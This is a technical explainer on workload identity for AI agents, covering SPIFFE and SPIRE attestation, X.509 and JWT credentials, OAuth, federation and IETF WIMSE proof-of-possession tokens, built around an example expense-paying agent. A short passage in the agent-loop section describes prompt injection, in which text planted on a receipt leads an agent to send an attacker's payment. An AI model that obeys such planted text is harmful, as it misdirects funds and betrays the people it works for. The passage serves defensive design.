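# Workload identity for AI agents: SPIFFE, cloud federation and IETF WIMSE

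## What workload identity is and why it is being applied to AI agents

Workload identity gives running software a name that other software can check. An identity system examines what a program is and where it runs, then issues it a credential that expires within minutes or hours. The program doesn't need a stored password or API key (a secret string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling). *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, Internet-Draft revision 08, 6 July 2026) defines a workload as software that executes for a specific purpose, possibly as several running copies, called workload instances. An instance may run for months, like a database, or for a fraction of a second, like a function that answers one request.

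SPIFFE, an open standard with a reference implementation called SPIRE, is probably the best-known scheme. Cloud providers offer workload identity federation, in which they exchange another issuer's workload token for a short-lived one of their own. Since 2024, the WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has been writing common specifications. Engineers designed most of this for ordinary server software, and some of them now want to use it for AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and act on its output through tools until a task ends.

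Suppose the company that owns example.com runs one such agent to handle expenses. The agent runs in Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and moves containers (packaged programs) across a pool of machines. It reads the receipts that employees submit and calls a payments tool to reimburse them. Sometimes it starts subagents, other agents that each do part of the work. The payments tool moves money, so it has to check who is calling.

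### The first secret

Suppose Kubernetes starts a new copy of the expense agent, which needs a password to use the payments tool. A developer could encrypt the password and ship it with the program, but the program would then need the decryption key. The key could be stored in a secrets repository such as HashiCorp Vault, but the program would need another credential to log in to the repository. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox et al., 2020), a book about SPIFFE, describes this as a regress in which protecting any one secret produces a new secret to protect.

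A person could break the regress by installing a secret by hand at every deployment. That works for ten servers, but not when Kubernetes starts and stops copies of a workload all day. Developers can also write the secret into the source code or the machine image, but such secrets often end up in public repositories.

The solution is to identify the program through a system that can observe it directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, already records which process is making a request, and the cloud provider records which virtual machine it started. Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes, based the original SPIFFE proposal on the kernel's record. A process requests its identity without presenting anything, and the identity system gets the facts about that process from the kernel. SPIRE implements this idea as a series of checks called attestation. This approach still requires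 trust in the kernel and the cloud account, because anyone who controls either one can probably obtain whatever identities the system would issue there.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

A program that passes the checks usually ends up with a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers called the private key and the public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the private key.

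A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate links the key to a name. The expense agent's software generates a key pair and sends the public key and the requested name to a certificate authority. The authority checks that the requester is entitled to the name, then signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date. When the agent later connects to the payments tool, it presents this certificate and signs some data with its private key, which it never shares. The payments tool checks the agent's signature using the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate using the authority's public key, which it already has.

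The usual format, X.509, dates from 1988. An authority can delegate to lower authorities, and as Feldman and colleagues point out, any of them can sign a certificate for any name. SPIFFE limits the damage from this well-known weakness by dividing names into trust domains. A trust domain is a set of systems under one authority, whose keys authenticate every identity in it. Someone who steals another company's signing key therefore can't issue valid identities under example.com.

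Certificates are mainly used in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks the bank's certificate, but the bank checks your identity with a password. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates, so the payments tool and the expense agent verify each other before exchanging data.

The other common credential is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a short piece of structured text with a signature attached. It typically includes a subject, intended audience and expiry time, and the recipient checks the signature against the issuer's published keys. A JWT travels inside the request, which helps when a gateway sits between caller and service, because the gateway usually ends the caller's TLS connection and opens a new one to the service.

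A signature stops people from forging a JWT but not from copying one, and a plain JWT is often a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. With proof of possession, the issuer ties the token to a public key, and the caller must sign with the matching private key to use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one version for web requests. With every request, the caller sends a small signed proof that covers the HTTP method, the target address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't make that proof. Malicious code running inside the legitimate program can, because it can use the private key without extracting it, and the specification treats that case as out of scope.

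All of this is authentication, which establishes who is calling, not authorization, which determines what the caller may do. With mutual TLS, the payments tool can verify that the caller is the expense agent, but a separate rule must determine whether that agent may send someone 4,000 euros. SPIFFE deliberately leaves such rules to others.

### OAuth in brief

OAuth is the standard way to grant software limited access to an online service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins by describing the practice OAuth replaces, in which people gave their passwords to third-party applications. Each application then had all of the user's access indefinitely, and the user could revoke it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

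Suppose an employee keeps her receipts in an online storage service and wants the expense agent to read them. The agent, called the *client*, requests access. She logs in to an *authorization server* and approves the request there, so the agent never receives her password. The authorization server authenticates the agent and issues an *access token*, a string that represents specific permissions for a specific period. The agent presents the token to the storage service, which validates it and returns the receipts. A client can also get a token using only its own credentials, with no user involved. The expense agent might do this for routine payments the company has approved in advance.

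The client still has to authenticate to the authorization server, and many clients do so with a stored client secret, which brings back the first-secret problem. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends key pairs instead, so that the server has no client secrets to leak. It also advises issuers to bind access tokens to their sender and to limit each token to one service, or at most a few.

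A program often holds a token that is valid for one service but needs to call another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* defines a request for swapping one token for another. In its worked example, a front-end server receives a user's access token and sends it to the authorization server with the address of a backend. The front-end server authenticates with an identifier and a stored secret, and gets back a token for that backend that is valid for one minute. The request can carry a *subject token* for the party on whose behalf the work is done and an *actor token* for the party doing it, so the new token can name both the employee and the expense agent.

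### The agent loop

In an early draft on authentication between agents, Kasselman and Lombardo describe an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until either the model or the agent's own logic ends the loop. In a simplified pass through this loop, the expense agent's program sends the model the text of a receipt and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may name a tool and its inputs, such as a payment of 43.20 euros to employee 1182. The program reads that text, calls the payments tool over the network, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the updated record back to the model.

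The program makes the network calls. The model, which often runs on another company's servers, produces text and never connects to the payments tool. The credential therefore belongs to the program, and the payments tool authenticates the program.

This matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a line on a receipt, and the model treats it as an instruction. If the program acts on the model's output, it sends the payment the attacker requested over a valid mutual TLS connection.

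### What agents use today

Agents seem to mostly use API keys. The best evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language-model applications to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and example.com's payments tool could be one. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the user typically puts a long-term key in the host application's configuration file, and the application passes it to the server as a command-line argument or an environment variable. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab all worked this way.

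*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, gives the most detailed count of these credentials. Skverer collected 5,205 open-source repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify their README files. About 88% of servers needed some credential, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

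These figures are less certain than they look. About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real servers, so the percentages probably describe closer to 3,600 servers than 5,200. Another 26.4% were classified as "Unknown", which Skverer attributes partly to the classifier's difficulties. If most of those servers used OAuth, its share would be much larger, though static keys would still have a majority. READMEs also describe what developers intended, which may differ from what companies run.

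Two newer studies probed live servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 28,715 candidates through internet search engines and confirmed 7,973 by sending each candidate an MCP handshake. Of the confirmed servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. Skverer's 8.5% figure for OAuth mainly covers how a server authenticates to the service behind it, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured what a server requires from its callers, so the two figures don't show that OAuth use has grown. A server could require OAuth from its callers and still use a five-year-old API key to reach the service behind it.

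Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records that anyone could query. All 119 of the OAuth servers they could fully test had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design*, an August 2026 study, reports a worse figure, with 380 of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited lacking OAuth. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, it also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands for callers with no credential. The two teams drew different samples, which may explain much of the gap between their figures.

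None of these studies reports a separate figure for workload credentials, so they can't show how many agents already use SPIFFE or something like it.

### Why a one-hour credential is safer to lose

Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and verified 2,117 of them as valid, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). In a set of leaked credentials that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later, at least three years after they were confirmed, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

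SPIFFE credentials commonly rotate every hour, so one stolen at a random moment works for half an hour on average, then expires even if nobody noticed the theft. With a long-lived key, the owner has to discover the leak, find every program that uses the key and replace it everywhere without causing an outage. Short lifetimes also avoid the need for the lists of revoked certificates that certificate authorities can publish. Feldman and colleagues note that most software keeps accepting certificates when it can't reach the list.

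Short lifetimes put more load on the issuer, and a program that can't renew its credential during a network failure soon loses access. Even an hour is long enough for a script to send a lot of payments. And an attacker who controls the program itself, rather than a copy of its credential, may wait for the next credential.

### Where SPIFFE and WIMSE came from

Large companies built their own solutions to the first-secret problem before a standard existed. Google rolled out an internal system called LOAS around 2005, according to *Intro*, a conference talk on SPIFFE by Jessup and Feldman (2018). Netflix built one called Metatron, which issued certificates to individual server instances. Beda proposed SPIFFE at the GlueCon conference in 2016. Engineers who had built such systems then met at Netflix, realised they had repeatedly built much the same thing, and began work on a common standard.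 The first versions of SPIFFE and SPIRE came out at the KubeCon conference in 2017, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure, accepted both in April 2018.

The IETF came to the subject later, and its record for *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* starts in September 2023 with a proposal for an exploratory session at its 118th meeting. Gilman presented the existing standard there in *Quick intro to SPIFFE*. The IETF approved the group's charter on 7 March 2024, and WIMSE first met as a working group at IETF 119 later that month. The charter came with six milestones, none of which mentions AI. One is a way to carry claims from SPIFFE-identified services to services that OAuth protects.

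That changed in 2026, when the group adopted the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a layered model that combines existing standards for agent identity. Pieter Kasselman, who became a co-chair of WIMSE in 2024 and works at the security company Defakto, makes the case for AIMS in an abstract for SPIFFE's tenth-anniversary event, *Community Day 2026* (2026). He argues that static keys "can't keep up" with agents that start on demand, act for users and for other agents, and choose their tools at runtime. The model grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). Revision 03, from July 2026, proposes no new protocols and relies on WIMSE and OAuth instead.

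## How SPIFFE and SPIRE verify a process and issue its credential

SPIFFE defines how to write a workload's name, how to put that name into a signed credential, and how a program collects the credential from the machine it runs on. It doesn't define how an operator decides which program gets which name. SPIRE decides this by checking first the machine and then the process against a list an administrator wrote beforehand.

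### The SPIFFE ID

The expense agent's name could be `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent`. It looks like a web address, but no server has to exist at that address. The trust domain is `example.com`, and the rest is the path. By a common convention, this path contains the names of the Kubernetes namespace (`ns`), a partition of the cluster, and the service account (`sa`), the account under which Kubernetes runs a program. The administrator decides what the path means under SPIFFE, and could instead use a random identifier and keep the details in a separate database.

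The trust domain name in a SPIFFE ID may contain only lowercase letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores, with no port number or user name. Path segments may also contain capital letters and are case-sensitive. A path can't have empty segments, percent-encoded characters, a trailing slash, or the relative segments `.` and `..`. The ID can't include a query string or fragment. Software must accept IDs of up to 2,048 bytes and shouldn't create longer ones. The trust domain name can be at most 255 bytes.

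No authority assigns trust domain names, so no technical measure stops another company from calling its own trust domain `example.com`. That company's credentials would still fail validation at the real `example.com` because its keys would differ. But the two trust domains could never federate, so SPIFFE advises operators to base the name on an internet domain they own.

### The certificate

An SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) contains a SPIFFE ID, a signature from the trust domain's authority and, in some formats, a public key. The X.509-SVID is an ordinary certificate with a few extra restrictions, so most TLS software can use it. The table shows an X.509-SVID that SPIRE might issue to the expense agent, alongside the rules in SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specification and two of SPIRE's defaults.

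| Field | Expense agent's certificate | Rule or default |
|---|---|---|
| Subject Alternative Name | `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent` | Exactly one URI; DNS names may appear beside it |
| Subject | `C=US, O=SPIRE` | Optional |
| Basic Constraints | CA: false | True only for certificates that sign others |
| Key Usage | digitalSignature | Mandatory; never keyCertSign or cRLSign |
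| Extended Key Usage | serverAuth, clientAuth | Recommended; both values if present |
| Validity | 10:00 to 11:00 | One hour by default in SPIRE |
| Public key | Elliptic curve, P-256 | SPIRE's default key type |

When the expense agent connects, the payments tool reads the trust domain from the certificate and selects the public keys it holds for that domain. It checks the signatures and dates as it would for any certificate. SPIFFE then requires it to check that the name starts with `spiffe` and has a path, that the CA flag is false, and that the two signing permissions are absent. These checks reject an authority's own certificate, which has no path in its name and must never authenticate a caller. The payments tool must also reject a certificate with two URIs, because one program might authorize the first name while another logs the second.

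Selecting keys by trust domain compensates for limited software support for name constraints, an X.509 feature that could restrict an authority to names under `example.com`. According to SPIFFE, few libraries support name constraints for URIs, and the rest will reject any certificate that uses them.

### The token

A JWT-SVID suits callers whose requests pass through a gateway. The expense agent's token for the payments tool would look roughly like this before encoding and signing:

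```
header: { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "k7", "typ": "JWT" }
claims: { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent",
          "aud": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/payments",
          "exp": 1796465100 }
```

The `alg` header gives the signature algorithm. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* permits nine, all of which use a private key to sign and a public key to verify. Validators must reject all other tokens, including unsigned ones and those signed with a shared secret, which have caused security holes in other JWT software. The `kid` header identifies the signing key, and `typ` identifies the kind of token. Both are optional, and the token can't carry any other header.

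The token's `sub` claim holds the SPIFFE ID, `aud` holds the intended recipient, and `exp` holds the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The payments tool verifies the signature using the keys for the trust domain in `sub`. It rejects the token if `aud` doesn't include its own name or if `exp` has passed, allowing for small differences between clocks. It can also send the token to the SPIRE node agent running on its machine for validation. SPIFFE recommends this because hand-written validation code often contains mistakes.

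The token contains no public key, so it is a bearer token. If the expense agent's token listed both the payments tool and a receipt archive as recipients, the archive could forward it to the payments tool and impersonate the expense agent. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends a single recipient per token. A token may also carry a unique identifier, but validators don't have to record the identifiers they have seen. A newer optional format, the WIT-SVID, binds the token to a public key.

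### How the server checks a machine

A SPIRE deployment has a server that signs the credentials for one trust domain and a node agent on every machine that distributes them. The server keeps its records in an SQL database and its signing keys in memory, on disk, or in a service such as AWS KMS, which signs data without releasing the key. The server can act as its own root authority or get a signing certificate from a certificate authority the company already runs.

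Before the server issues a credential for a new machine, it must verify the machine's identity, and the machine must verify the server's. For the second check, the SPIRE node agent usually starts with a copy of the server's public keys, which the operator supplies in a file or at an HTTPS address. A testing option, `insecure_bootstrap`, skips this check, so an attacker who intercepts the connection could pose as the server.

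The evidence used to verify a machine depends on where the machine runs. On AWS, the SPIRE node agent sends an instance identity document, which is an AWS-signed description of the virtual machine. The server verifies the signature and reads the account, region and instance from the document. Other programs on the machine can often fetch the same document, so SPIRE normally accepts it only once per machine.

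In Kubernetes, the SPIRE node agent runs in its own pod, a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. Kubernetes gives that pod a signed, short-lived token. The SPIRE server verifies the token through the cluster's API and identifies the cluster and machine it came from.

A company's own hardware may have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a private key and doesn't release it. The server checks a certificate for that key, then sends a challenge that only the chip can answer. For a machine with none of this evidence, the server can generate a join token, a random string that expires after ten minutes by default. Someone has to deliver the string to the machine, which brings back the first-secret problem on a small scale.

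Once the server verifies the evidence, it issues the SPIRE node agent its own SVID, which the node agent uses to authenticate all its later requests.

### The registration entry

The server now recognises the machine, but the programs on it don't have SPIFFE IDs yet. An administrator assigns these through registration entries, each of which combines a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors, and a parent ID. The parent ID determines which SPIRE node agents may obtain the SPIFFE ID, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*.

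Suppose example.com wants the expense agent to run on any machine in its production cluster. The administrator could create two entries:

```
spire-server entry create -node \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/nodes/prod \
  -selector k8s_psat:cluster:prod

spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/nodes/prod \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent \
  -selector k8s:ns:finance \
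  -selector k8s:sa:expense-agent
```

The first entry gives a shared name to every machine that passed the Kubernetes check for the cluster `prod`. The second lets any of those machines obtain the expense agent's identity for a process in the namespace `finance` that runs under the service account `expense-agent`. A process must match every selector in the entry, but its other properties don't matter.

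| Process | Namespace | Service account | User ID | Gets the identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the expense agent | `finance` | `expense-agent` | 1000 | Yes |
| A payroll report | `finance` | `reports` | 1000 | No |
| A test copy of the expense agent | `staging` | `expense-agent` | 1000 | No |
| A script running under the agent's account | `finance` | `expense-agent` | 0 | Yes |

The script gets the identity because neither selector describes the program's code. The administrator could exclude some impostors by adding a selector for the container image, but would then have to update the entry with every new release.

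### How a process collects its credential

When a copy of the expense agent starts, it connects to a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The environment variable `SPIFFE_ENDPOINT_SOCKET` usually contains the socket's location. The agent requests an X.509-SVID by sending an empty request through the socket to the Workload API, SPIFFE's standard interface for collecting credentials.

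The SPIFFE specification forbids the Workload API from requiring callers to authenticate, because a program that has just started may not have a secret to authenticate with. Each request does carry a fixed header, `workload.spiffe.io: true`, but the header is public and doesn't prove who the caller is. It protects against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a program into sending a request to an address the attacker chooses. The attacker often can't set the headers of that request, so it would lack the required one.

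The SPIRE node agent reads the caller's process ID from the kernel's record of the socket. One plug-in looks up the process's user and group. Another identifies its container, then queries the Kubernetes software on that machine for the pod's namespace and service account. The expense agent takes no part in these checks, and SPIFFE doesn't allow any method that would require its participation.

The SPIRE node agent compares what it found about the calling process with the registration entries for its machine. If none matches, the caller gets the error `PermissionDenied` and may try again later, since a new entry takes time to reach the node agent. By default, the server reloads its entries every five seconds and each node agent synchronises with it every five seconds, so a new entry should normally work within about ten seconds.

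If an entry matches, the SPIRE node agent usually has the certificate ready, because it fetches certificates in advance by default. For each one, it generates a key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server confirms that this SPIRE node agent may obtain the name, then signs the certificate. The expense agent receives the certificate, its private key and the trust domain's public keys over the socket. The private key arrives unencrypted, and the SPIRE node agent keeps a copy.

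The expense agent keeps the connection open, and the SPIRE node agent sends a complete new set of certificates and keys whenever the expense agent's certificate or the trust domain's keys change. The expense agent discards anything missing from the new set. The SPIRE node agent provides tokens only on request. The expense agent asks for a token for a particular recipient, and the SPIRE node agent supplies it from its cache or has the server sign a new one.

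### How long a stolen copy works

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for an X.509-SVID and five minutes for a JWT-SVID. The SPIRE node agent renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

Suppose the server signs the expense agent's certificate at 10:00. The replacement arrives at 10:30, but the old certificate stays valid until 11:00. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key at 10:00 can use them for 60 minutes, and one who copies them just before 10:30 can use them for about 30. In general, if a certificate has lifetime *L* and is renewed at *L*/2, a copy stolen at a random moment works for between *L*/2 and *L*, or 3*L*/4 on average. Under the defaults, that average is 45 minutes. It would be 30 minutes if the expense agent kept each certificate until it expired.

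The sample configuration file in the same server reference sets a longer certificate lifetime of six hours. If operators start from that file, a stolen certificate would work for three to six hours.

A stolen token works for at most five minutes plus the clock allowance, but a stolen certificate and key may give a thief access even after the certificate expires, because TLS software normally checks certificates only when a connection opens. A thief who connects at 10:59 may be able to keep sending payments after 11:00 unless the payments tool closes old connections.

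Deleting the registration entry stops renewals but doesn't cancel certificates the server has already signed. The Workload API can deliver lists of revoked certificates, but according to SPIFFE, the usual way to withdraw an SVID is to let it expire.

### Trust bundles

A trust domain's trust bundle contains the public keys that verify its SVIDs. The bundle is a JSON document that labels each key `x509-svid` or `jwt-svid`, according to the kind of credential it can verify. A sequence number shows which of two versions is newer, and a refresh hint gives how many seconds to wait before checking for an update.

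To replace a signing key, the operator publishes a bundle with both the old key and the new one, so verifiers accept credentials signed with either. Once every credential signed with the old key has expired, the operator publishes a bundle without that key. SPIRE rotates keys this way automatically, with a default signing key lifetime of 24 hours. In an emergency, an operator also revokes a key by leaving it out of the bundle. SPIFFE requires verifiers to reject every SVID from a trust domain that publishes an empty list of keys.

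### Federation between two trust domains

Suppose example.com starts using a payments tool run by a card company, whose trust domain is `cards.example`. The expense agent needs the card company's bundle to verify the tool, and the tool needs example.com's bundle to verify the expense agent. Each company publishes its own bundle at an HTTPS address and configures its server to fetch the other's. On example.com's side the configuration would be:

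```
federates_with "cards.example" {
  bundle_endpoint_url = "https://cards.example/bundle.json"
  bundle_endpoint_profile "https_web" {}
}
```

The `https_web` profile authenticates the address with a public web certificate, so a fraudulent certificate for that address could let an attacker substitute other keys. The alternative, `https_spiffe`, authenticates it with an X.509-SVID, but the administrator must also configure the SPIFFE ID of the card company's bundle server and provide a trustworthy way to get its first bundle.

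The administrator adds `-federatesWith spiffe://cards.example` to the expense agent's registration entry, and the SPIRE node agent includes the card company's bundle in its next delivery. When the two programs connect, each selects the bundle for the trust domain named in the other's certificate. SPIFFE forbids operators from merging bundles into one list. If example.com did so, the card company's authority could sign a certificate for `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent`, and example.com's own services would accept it. The Envoy network proxy follows this rule by choosing the bundle before it validates the certificate, according to its *SPIFFE Certificate Validator (proto)* documentation.

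The refresh hint limits how fast a company can withdraw a compromised key from its partners. SPIFFE recommends checking every five minutes when a bundle has no hint. The sample bundle in its documentation sets the hint to 28 days, so a partner that followed it could keep accepting a stolen signing key for four weeks.

Federation lets the card company verify names, but the company can't judge how carefully example.com assigned them, so it relies on example.com's administrators, machine checks and registration entries. It also has to write its own rules about what each name may do, since a role called "admin" at one company means nothing at the other. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, objects that people must configure each federation relationship in advance, while an AI agent may discover only during a task which outside service it needs. The objection seems right for agents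 that search for new services, but weaker for the expense agent, since a company will probably want to vet anyone who handles its payments.

### What the design assumes about its workloads

SPIRE works best when the operator controls the machines, knows the workloads in advance and doesn't need to tell copies of a workload apart.

The operator has to control the infrastructure because the SPIRE node agent must run on the same host as the workload. It identifies callers by querying the system they run on, and Segat describes SPIRE's attestation as local by construction. If the expense agent ran inside another company's hosted agent service, example.com normally could not install a SPIRE node agent there.

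SPIRE offers ways to get credentials for a workload that can't collect its own. Its Delegated Identity API lets an authorized program request them on the workload's behalf. The program can supply the selectors itself, and the SPIRE node agent returns any matching SVID without further checks. The program can therefore impersonate any workload that the node agent serves. With the experimental Broker API, the authorized program only identifies a process or a Kubernetes object, and the node agent gathers the selectors. Both APIs require a trusted node agent.

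Workloads also need a registration entry before they can get a name. In Kubernetes, a companion program, SPIRE Controller Manager, can create entries from a template, which suits ordinary services. It helps less when the expense agent starts a subagent inside its own process. This creates no new process or pod, so no selector distinguishes the subagent from its parent. An operator could give every run of an agent a separate name by starting each one in its own pod, but each run would then need its own entry, which takes a few seconds to propagate.

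Every copy of a process that matches the same registration entry gets the same SPIFFE ID, and copies on one machine also get the same certificate and private key from the SPIRE node agent's cache. This is convenient for a web server with 50 identical replicas. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances and that workload identity distinguishes them, but SPIRE can do that only if the operator writes entries that separate them. The paper also says that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", which is true whatever entries the operator writes.

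### Load and running costs

Signing certificates puts a modest load on the server. If example.com has 1,000 machines with 50 certificates each, the server has to renew 50,000 certificates every 30 minutes, or about 28 per second. By default, it accepts up to 500 certificate requests and 500 token requests per second from each IP address.

Tokens create more work for the server because they last five minutes and each one is for a single recipient. If each of those 50,000 identities kept a current token for three services, the server would have to sign at least 500 tokens per second. The server reference includes several settings that reduce database load in very large deployments, so the database probably becomes a bottleneck before signing does.

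The SPIRE server accepts one machine attestation per second from each IP address. If a load balancer hides the machines' addresses, they all share that limit, and 1,000 machines that had to attest again at once would need about 17 minutes. SPIRE can read the original addresses from the load balancer if the operator enables the PROXY protocol.

SPIRL, which sells a different SPIFFE implementation, publishes starting values for memory and processor reservations that it says come from real operations. Its equivalent of the SPIRE node agent reserves 64 MiB of memory and one fortieth of a processor core, or about 63 GiB and 25 cores across 1,000 machines. Its server reserves 256 MiB and a quarter of a core, so at that scale the agents account for most of the reserved memory and processor capacity. SPIRE's requirements may differ.

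Staff time probably costs more than hardware. Aembit, a vendor with a commercial interest in making SPIRE look difficult, says a production deployment needs several servers, a shared PostgreSQL or MySQL database, protected storage for the signing keys, and a SPIRE node agent on every machine in every environment. Programs that can't call the Workload API need a helper to fetch certificates for them. SPIRE's documentation describes the same kinds of components, so the list looks fair. A company with one small cluster could run much less, if it can tolerate an outage when its only server fails.

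### When the server is down

When the server fails, programs that already have certificates keep working until those certificates expire. Under the default settings, that happens 30 to 60 minutes into the outage. Tokens expire within five minutes, so an expense agent that relies on them would stop making payments much sooner.

While the SPIRE server is down, new copies of a workload can start if the node's SPIRE agent already holds the workload's certificate. New machines can't join, and new registration entries don't take effect. Each agent retries after five seconds, then waits about 1.5 times longer after every failure, up to roughly four minutes, so some machines may take a few minutes to detect that the server is back.

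If a SPIRE node agent misses a change of signing keys during a long outage, its trust bundle will be out of date and it may no longer recognise the server. By default, an administrator then has to restore the connection by hand. An optional setting lets the agent fetch a fresh bundle and start over, after a ten-minute delay that gives some protection against an impostor server.

Operators can reduce the risk by running several servers on one database. They can also arrange servers in tiers, with a top server that holds the root key and lower servers that sign for individual regions or clusters. According to SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE*, the lower servers keep operating if the top tier goes down.

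Another option is to issue certificates that last longer. The `availability_target` setting keeps a minimum amount of time remaining on every certificate. This target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate must last at least 12 hours longer than the target. With a 36-hour certificate and a 24-hour target, the SPIRE node agent renews after 12 hours. The expense agent could then keep working for a full day without the server, but a stolen copy of its certificate would also work for 24 to 36 hours instead of 30 to 60 minutes.

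### When an attacker controls a machine

An attacker with full control of a machine can read the private keys in the SPIRE node agent's memory. They can also use the node agent's own credential to request any identity whose parent ID covers that machine, even if the workload isn't running there. In the example, the parent is every machine in the production cluster, so an attacker who took over a machine that only served marketing pages could obtain the expense agent's certificate and call the payments tool. If the administrator had limited the parent to a few machines reserved for finance, the attacker would have had to break into one of those.

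The administrator can respond by banning the machine's SPIRE node agent, which removes it and prevents it from attesting again. The `evict` command removes the agent but lets it attest again. Neither command revokes certificates that the attacker already has, which by default are valid for up to an hour.

To cut them off sooner, the administrator can replace the trust domain's signing key. SPIRE has commands to prepare a new key, activate it, mark the old one as tainted so that workloads get replacement certificates, and finally remove the old one from the bundle. Removal invalidates every certificate signed with the old key, so removing it before legitimate workloads have renewed may take down healthy services. The same procedure applies if someone steals the server's signing key. That is much worse, because the thief can sign a certificate for any name in the trust domain until every verifier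 has the new bundle.

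## How WIMSE credentials prove who sent a request

An X.509-SVID identifies the expense agent only to the program at the other end of its TLS connection. If that program is a gateway, the payments tool behind it receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The gateway could write the agent's name into an HTTP header, but so could any other program that can reach the tool. *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) therefore doesn't let such a header override the certificate unless another mechanism protects the header.

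A JWT-SVID would get through the gateway to the payments tool, but it is a bearer token, so every proxy on the route would have a copy it could use.

WIMSE uses proof of possession. The agent's token contains its public key, and the agent sends a new signature with every request. It creates the signature with the matching private key. The working group first described this in a single protocol draft, then split it into one draft on credentials and three on ways to use them: mutual TLS, a signed proof token, and a signature over the HTTP request. Another draft defines workload identifiers.

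### The workload identifier

A WIMSE workload identifier is an absolute URI with a trust domain where a web address has its host name. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) sets much the same basic rules as SPIFFE, so the expense agent can keep its SPIFFE ID. A company that doesn't use SPIFFE can choose the new `wimse` scheme, which doesn't add SPIFFE's limits on path characters. An example is `wimse://trust.example.com/service/payment`.

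Receivers must compare the whole URI. The same trust domain may mean different things under `spiffe` and `wimse`, so identifiers that differ only in scheme are different identities. Rosomakho and Salowey also advise against matching on a prefix unless a policy explicitly calls for it. A rule that admitted everything under `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/` would let the payroll report in the same namespace call the payments tool. The trust domain decides whether an identifier names a whole workload or a single instance.

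### The certificate and the token

The Workload Identity Certificate (WIC) is an X.509 certificate with the workload identifier in its Subject Alternative Name. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) lists it as fully compatible with SPIFFE's X.509-SVID, so the expense agent can use the certificate it already gets from SPIRE. However, a WIC with a second URI might fail as an X.509-SVID, because SPIFFE prohibits any second URI, whereas WIMSE prohibits only a second workload identifier.

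The Workload Identity Token (WIT) is a JWT. If example.com's identity server issued one to the expense agent at 10:00, it might look like this before encoding and signing, with the long values shortened:

```
header: { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "k7", "typ": "wit+jwt" }
claims: { "iss": "https://identity.example.com",
          "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent",
          "exp": 1796468400,
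          "jti": "wit-0412",
          "cnf": { "jwk": { "alg": "ES256", "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                            "x": "3vQk...", "y": "Zp1m..." } } }
```

The `typ` header marks the token as a WIT, and `sub` holds the workload identifier. The main addition is the `cnf` (confirmation) claim, which contains the agent's public key and the one algorithm the agent may sign with. The `iss` claim names the issuer and `jti` identifies the individual token. Both are optional, though Campbell and colleagues recommend `iss` for audit logs.

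A WIT doesn't need to name a recipient, because the recipient appears in the signature that accompanies it. The expense agent can therefore use one WIT with every service it calls, which would reduce the load on the issuer. In the earlier example of 50,000 identities each calling three services, one-hour WITs renewed after 30 minutes would cut the load from at least 500 tokens per second to about 28.

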